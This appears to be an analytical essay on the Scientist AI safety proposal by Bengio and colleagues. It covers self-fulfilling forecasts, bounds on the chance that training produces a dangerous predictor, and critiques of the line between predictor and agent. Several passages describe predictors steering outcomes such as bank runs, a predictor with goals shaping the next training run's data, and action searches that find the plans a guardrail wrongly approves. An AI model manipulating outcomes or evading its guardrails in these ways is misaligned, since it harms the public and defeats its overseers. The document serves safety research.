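Take any relabeling σ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails in tomorrow's fair coin tosses. Write σQ for the predictor Q with its questions relabeled in the same way. If ν gives the probabilities of training steps, training is consequence-invariant when

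ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

for every such σ. Training that favored predictors which bring about heads would break this equation, because after relabeling it would have to favor tails.

The main example is a point that moves one step up or down a line each round. The probability of a step up equals the announced forecast, limited to the range from 0.25 to 0.75, so every forecast in that range is correct once announced. A predictor could therefore push the point towards +5 without losing accuracy, by forecasting 0.75 when the point is below +5 and 0.25 when it is above, and the free-rider argument does not rule this out.

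Swapping up and down is a symmetry of this world. A predictor that respects it must give forecasts at z and −z that add up to 1. The predictor that aims for +5 fails because it forecasts 0.75 at both 3 and −3, which add up to 1.5. But a predictor that aims for 0 passes, with forecasts of 0.25 at 3 and 0.75 at −3. The condition therefore excludes only goals that the swap changes, such as +5.

That is a serious limit outside toy worlds, because a bank run and a quiet month are not mirror images with equal prior probability. The paper does not analyze how many useful symmetries real harms have. The posterior satisfies the condition exactly, but a partly trained network with ordinary errors usually won't, so Bengio and colleagues impose it on the training process instead of on each network. They concede that the condition is hard to test from outside and that the exact relation between the formal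 and informal requirements is unsettled.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

Training may produce a predictor that steers even if it doesn't reward steering, so Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that this happens.

The designers name a harmful event H. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the log odds of H compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the estimated rise reaches a threshold. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log odds of H under the true posterior Pₙ by more than a second threshold, A_safe.

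Next, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their value of J, so that predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior. Two quantities then matter:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within any band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most

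C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the fraction of predictors that are dangerous after training is at most the largest possible fraction before training times the largest factor by which training can multiply it. The average over bands therefore has the same bound. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band and training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because it holds for any probability.

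The difficulty is showing that the product is small. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harms need many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail must wrongly approve 100 critical messages for each user. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10^−20,000 of predictors would make all 10,000. They call this argument a heuristic and do not assume independence. That assumption would be unjustified because neural networks generalize. A network that underrates the danger of one flattering message may underrate all of them, and if one shared flaw causes all 10,000 errors, 1 percent of predictors would make them all.

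An appendix shows how the estimate depends on the geometry of the errors. Suppose a predictor's errors are an arrow pointing in a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter for the harm. On average, 1 percent of the arrow's squared length lies in those 100. If a predictor is dangerous when that share reaches 5 percent, the appendix's formula gives an upper bound of about 10^−90 on the fraction of predictors that are dangerous. But if errors vary in only 2,000 dimensions, including the same 100, the average share is 5 percent and about half of the predictors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail in this way if harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the loss.

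For C_bad, the argument is that no training signal favors dangerous predictors, so training could concentrate on them only if they happened to correlate with something it does respond to, such as gradient size. Consequence-invariance supports this but does not imply it. Neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

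The starting point may also not be as safe as the argument needs. In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper from Bengio's group, one commenter described drawing a network's weights at random until the loss happens to be low, a method that people presumably would not consider safer than gradient descent. R_shell is roughly the fraction of networks produced this way that would be dangerous.

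A simpler result in the paper uses neither quantity but holds only in the limit. As the network approaches the posterior, deploying it becomes as safe as deploying the posterior itself. The result still requires the guardrail to work over a whole deployment as well as for single answers. If 1,000 answers each raised the log odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects added up, the probability of the disaster would rise from one in a million to about 2 percent.

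The paper's guarantee excludes a good deal:

- honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power
- hazards that the posterior itself fails to recognize
- misuse, and queries written to deceive the system
- a prior or dataset that somebody has engineered to cause harm
- agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors that interact

It also only partly addresses knowledge that a network has but cannot or does not express in words. LawZero is still developing the system, and the paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

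### Data shaped by earlier predictions

The dataset is fixed only within a run. Bengio and colleagues allow a later run to use a larger dataset that records what happened after earlier predictions. A series of runs is therefore a form of retraining, in which the effects of earlier predictions become part of the evidence for later ones.

Suppose the first dataset contains ten banks that nobody made forecasts about, and six of them failed. The predictor has no data on depositors, so it announces 0.6 for the next thousand banks. These are the banks with the 0.55 threshold, so depositors panic and 900 fail. A learner that ignores announcements would now put the chance of failure at about 0.9 and keep the panic going. The Scientist AI predictor can do better, because its data include the failure rates both without an announcement (six in ten) and with one (nine in ten). But nobody has announced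 0.5, so the predictor has little evidence about what that would do, and the only announcements known to be nearly correct are those that cause a panic.

This predictor was not selected for causing panics. An accidental error in a small sample started them, and the next training run used data from a world the error had changed. The design therefore allows forecasts to drift between training runs, towards whichever self-consistent forecast the history happens to lead to, as when retraining from 0.7 moves the newspaper's forecast for the bank to 0.9.

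Customers could still select for predictors that manipulate outcomes, as with the A/B tests. The design bars developers from choosing predictors by their results in deployment, but customers could move to a company whose record is better only because its forecasts keep the banks it covers panicking in predictable ways.

If one training run did produce a predictor with goals, that predictor could also do deliberate damage by influencing which observations enter the next run's dataset. Bengio and colleagues reply that the current run doesn't reward this. That is true, but it doesn't protect the next run, whose guarantee assumes that nobody has constructed its data to cause harm.

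### Choosing among correct forecasts

The predictor answers questions of the form "what if the announcement were q?" Something else must pick the q to announce. Bengio and colleagues give this job to the scaffold, ordinary code around the predictor. It looks for a value that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(output = q))

which is the condition for a self-consistent forecast, as estimated by the predictor.

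If several values qualify, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower probability of harm. For the newspaper's bank, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. If the chance of a run without any forecast is 0.5, announcing 0.9 raises the log odds of a run by 2.2 and announcing 0.1 lowers them by 2.2, so a scaffold designed to avoid runs announces 0.1. If no value qualifies, the scaffold can pick the one with the smallest gap between the forecast and the resulting probability. For the regulator's banks that value is 0.5, and the forecast is then wrong by 0.5 because the bank survives.

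Announcing 0.1 because it prevents a run is steering, but unlike in the earlier examples, people wrote the reason down and can argue about it. This is easy to accept for a bank run. It is harder to accept for an election in which a forecast of either 0.4 or 0.6 would come true if announced, because no criterion that favors one candidate is neutral. The audit also covers only the rule, not its inputs, which come from the predictor. If the predictor wrongly estimates that announcing 0.1 leads to a 0.2 chance of a run, the scaffold will discard the best option.

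### The smallest self-consistent set

Heitzig's proposal to forecast a range instead of a single probability avoids this choice, but it depends on how a correct set of probabilities is defined. Requiring only that the set contain the event's probability after the announcement isn't enough. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet that requirement, and neither contains the other, so the predictor still has to choose between them.

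Heitzig therefore asks for more. Write f(C) for the chance that results from announcing the set C, and f(∅) for the chance when there is no answer. Someone who hears C may narrow it down to a smaller set C′ and act on that. A set is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the chances that can result:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The empty set is a subset of every set, so the chance without an answer always belongs to C. Enlarging C can only add to the right-hand side, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem the equation has a smallest solution, which the system reports.

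The smallest set can have gaps. In one version of Heitzig's startup example, where vague answers unsettle the founder, the set consists of the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40. Heitzig therefore also considers requiring the answer to be an interval. The system then reports the smallest interval that contains both the chance if it gives no answer and the chance that would result from reporting each interval inside it.

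For the shaky bank, suppose again that the chance of failure without an announcement is 0.3, and that depositors treat an interval like its midpoint. The interval must start at 0.3, and the question is how far up it has to reach:

| Interval | Highest chance that a reading of it can cause | Does the interval contain it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 only | 0.34 | no |
| 0.3 to 0.34 | 0.372 | no |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.42 | no |
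| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

The answer is the interval from 0.3 to 0.5. If depositors act on the whole interval, the bank fails with probability 0.42. If they narrow it to any single number within it, the probability of failure still lies in the interval. The lower end is what a counterfactual oracle would have announced, and the upper end is the self-consistent forecast.

This result depends on the assumption in Heitzig's theorem that an interval never provokes a stronger reaction than the most extreme number in it. If depositors thought a vague answer meant the forecaster was hiding something, and the chance of failure rose to 0.7, the interval would be wrong.

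The rule's result also depends heavily on one estimate. For the newspaper's bank, if the estimated chance of a run if the system gives no answer is 0.59, the interval is 0.1 to 0.59. If the estimate is 0.61, the interval is 0.61 to 0.9. The system cannot openly choose between these intervals, but an error of 0.02 in the estimate would switch one for the other, and nobody observes the true value while the system keeps answering. Heitzig's rule removes discretion from the selection step, but the network that supplies the estimates still has to be honest. Heitzig offers the rule as a possible criterion for the Scientist AI scaffold, but notes that the scaffold announces a single output and would have to be changed to announce a set.

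### Does acting on the answers make it an agent?

Much of the published criticism concerns the line between predictors and agents. In the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic noted that an AI trained only to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once somebody labels its outputs "moves". A defender replied that the risk depends on how directly training rewards outcomes and for how long. In the defender's view, a system trained for years on a company's share price would almost certainly be a powerful agent, but a system trained only on its outputs would be much less likely to become one. The critic agreed that this was a spectrum and that the proposal moved in the right direction, but expected its safeguards to fail at superhuman ability.

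Another commenter claimed that the system is an agent if anyone acts on its advice. The reply was that an agent chooses its outputs to cause certain outcomes, so it would change them if people planned to respond differently, whereas an oracle's outputs depend only on what is true. A footnote to the reply excluded self-fulfilling prophecies, which are most of the cases that matter here. In those cases the truth depends on the answer, so a correct answer also has to change with people's planned responses.

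*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two other problems. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an AI agent to do it. Fornasiere and colleagues propose using another copy of the predictor to screen out queries whose answers are likely to cause significant harm, but this helps only if that copy recognizes the danger. The essay also argues that no amount of passive data can reveal what causes what without causal assumptions or experiments. A commenter answered that useful assumptions are easy to find, for instance that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The essay's author thought this would produce an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

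The essay has a point about forecasts that affect outcomes. The data from the thousand panicking banks could not show what a calmer announcement would do, and the simplest way to find out is to make one. In Bengio and colleagues' small, harmless test cases, people run experiments of this kind and record the results as data. It is an empirical question whether what a predictor learns from them carries over to a real bank run.

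Bengio no longer resists turning the predictor into an agent. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host recalled the objection that anyone could do this by asking the predictor which action would best achieve a goal. Bengio said that the research program plans to do so, with similar safety guarantees. Bengio warned that a clever search for actions would find the ones whose harm the predictor underestimates. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, a search through 100,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass. Bengio's partial answer is to have the predictor estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is and reject questions on which it is unreliable. This protects against errors the predictor can identify as likely, but a search that favors approved plans will also find errors the predictor makes with confidence.
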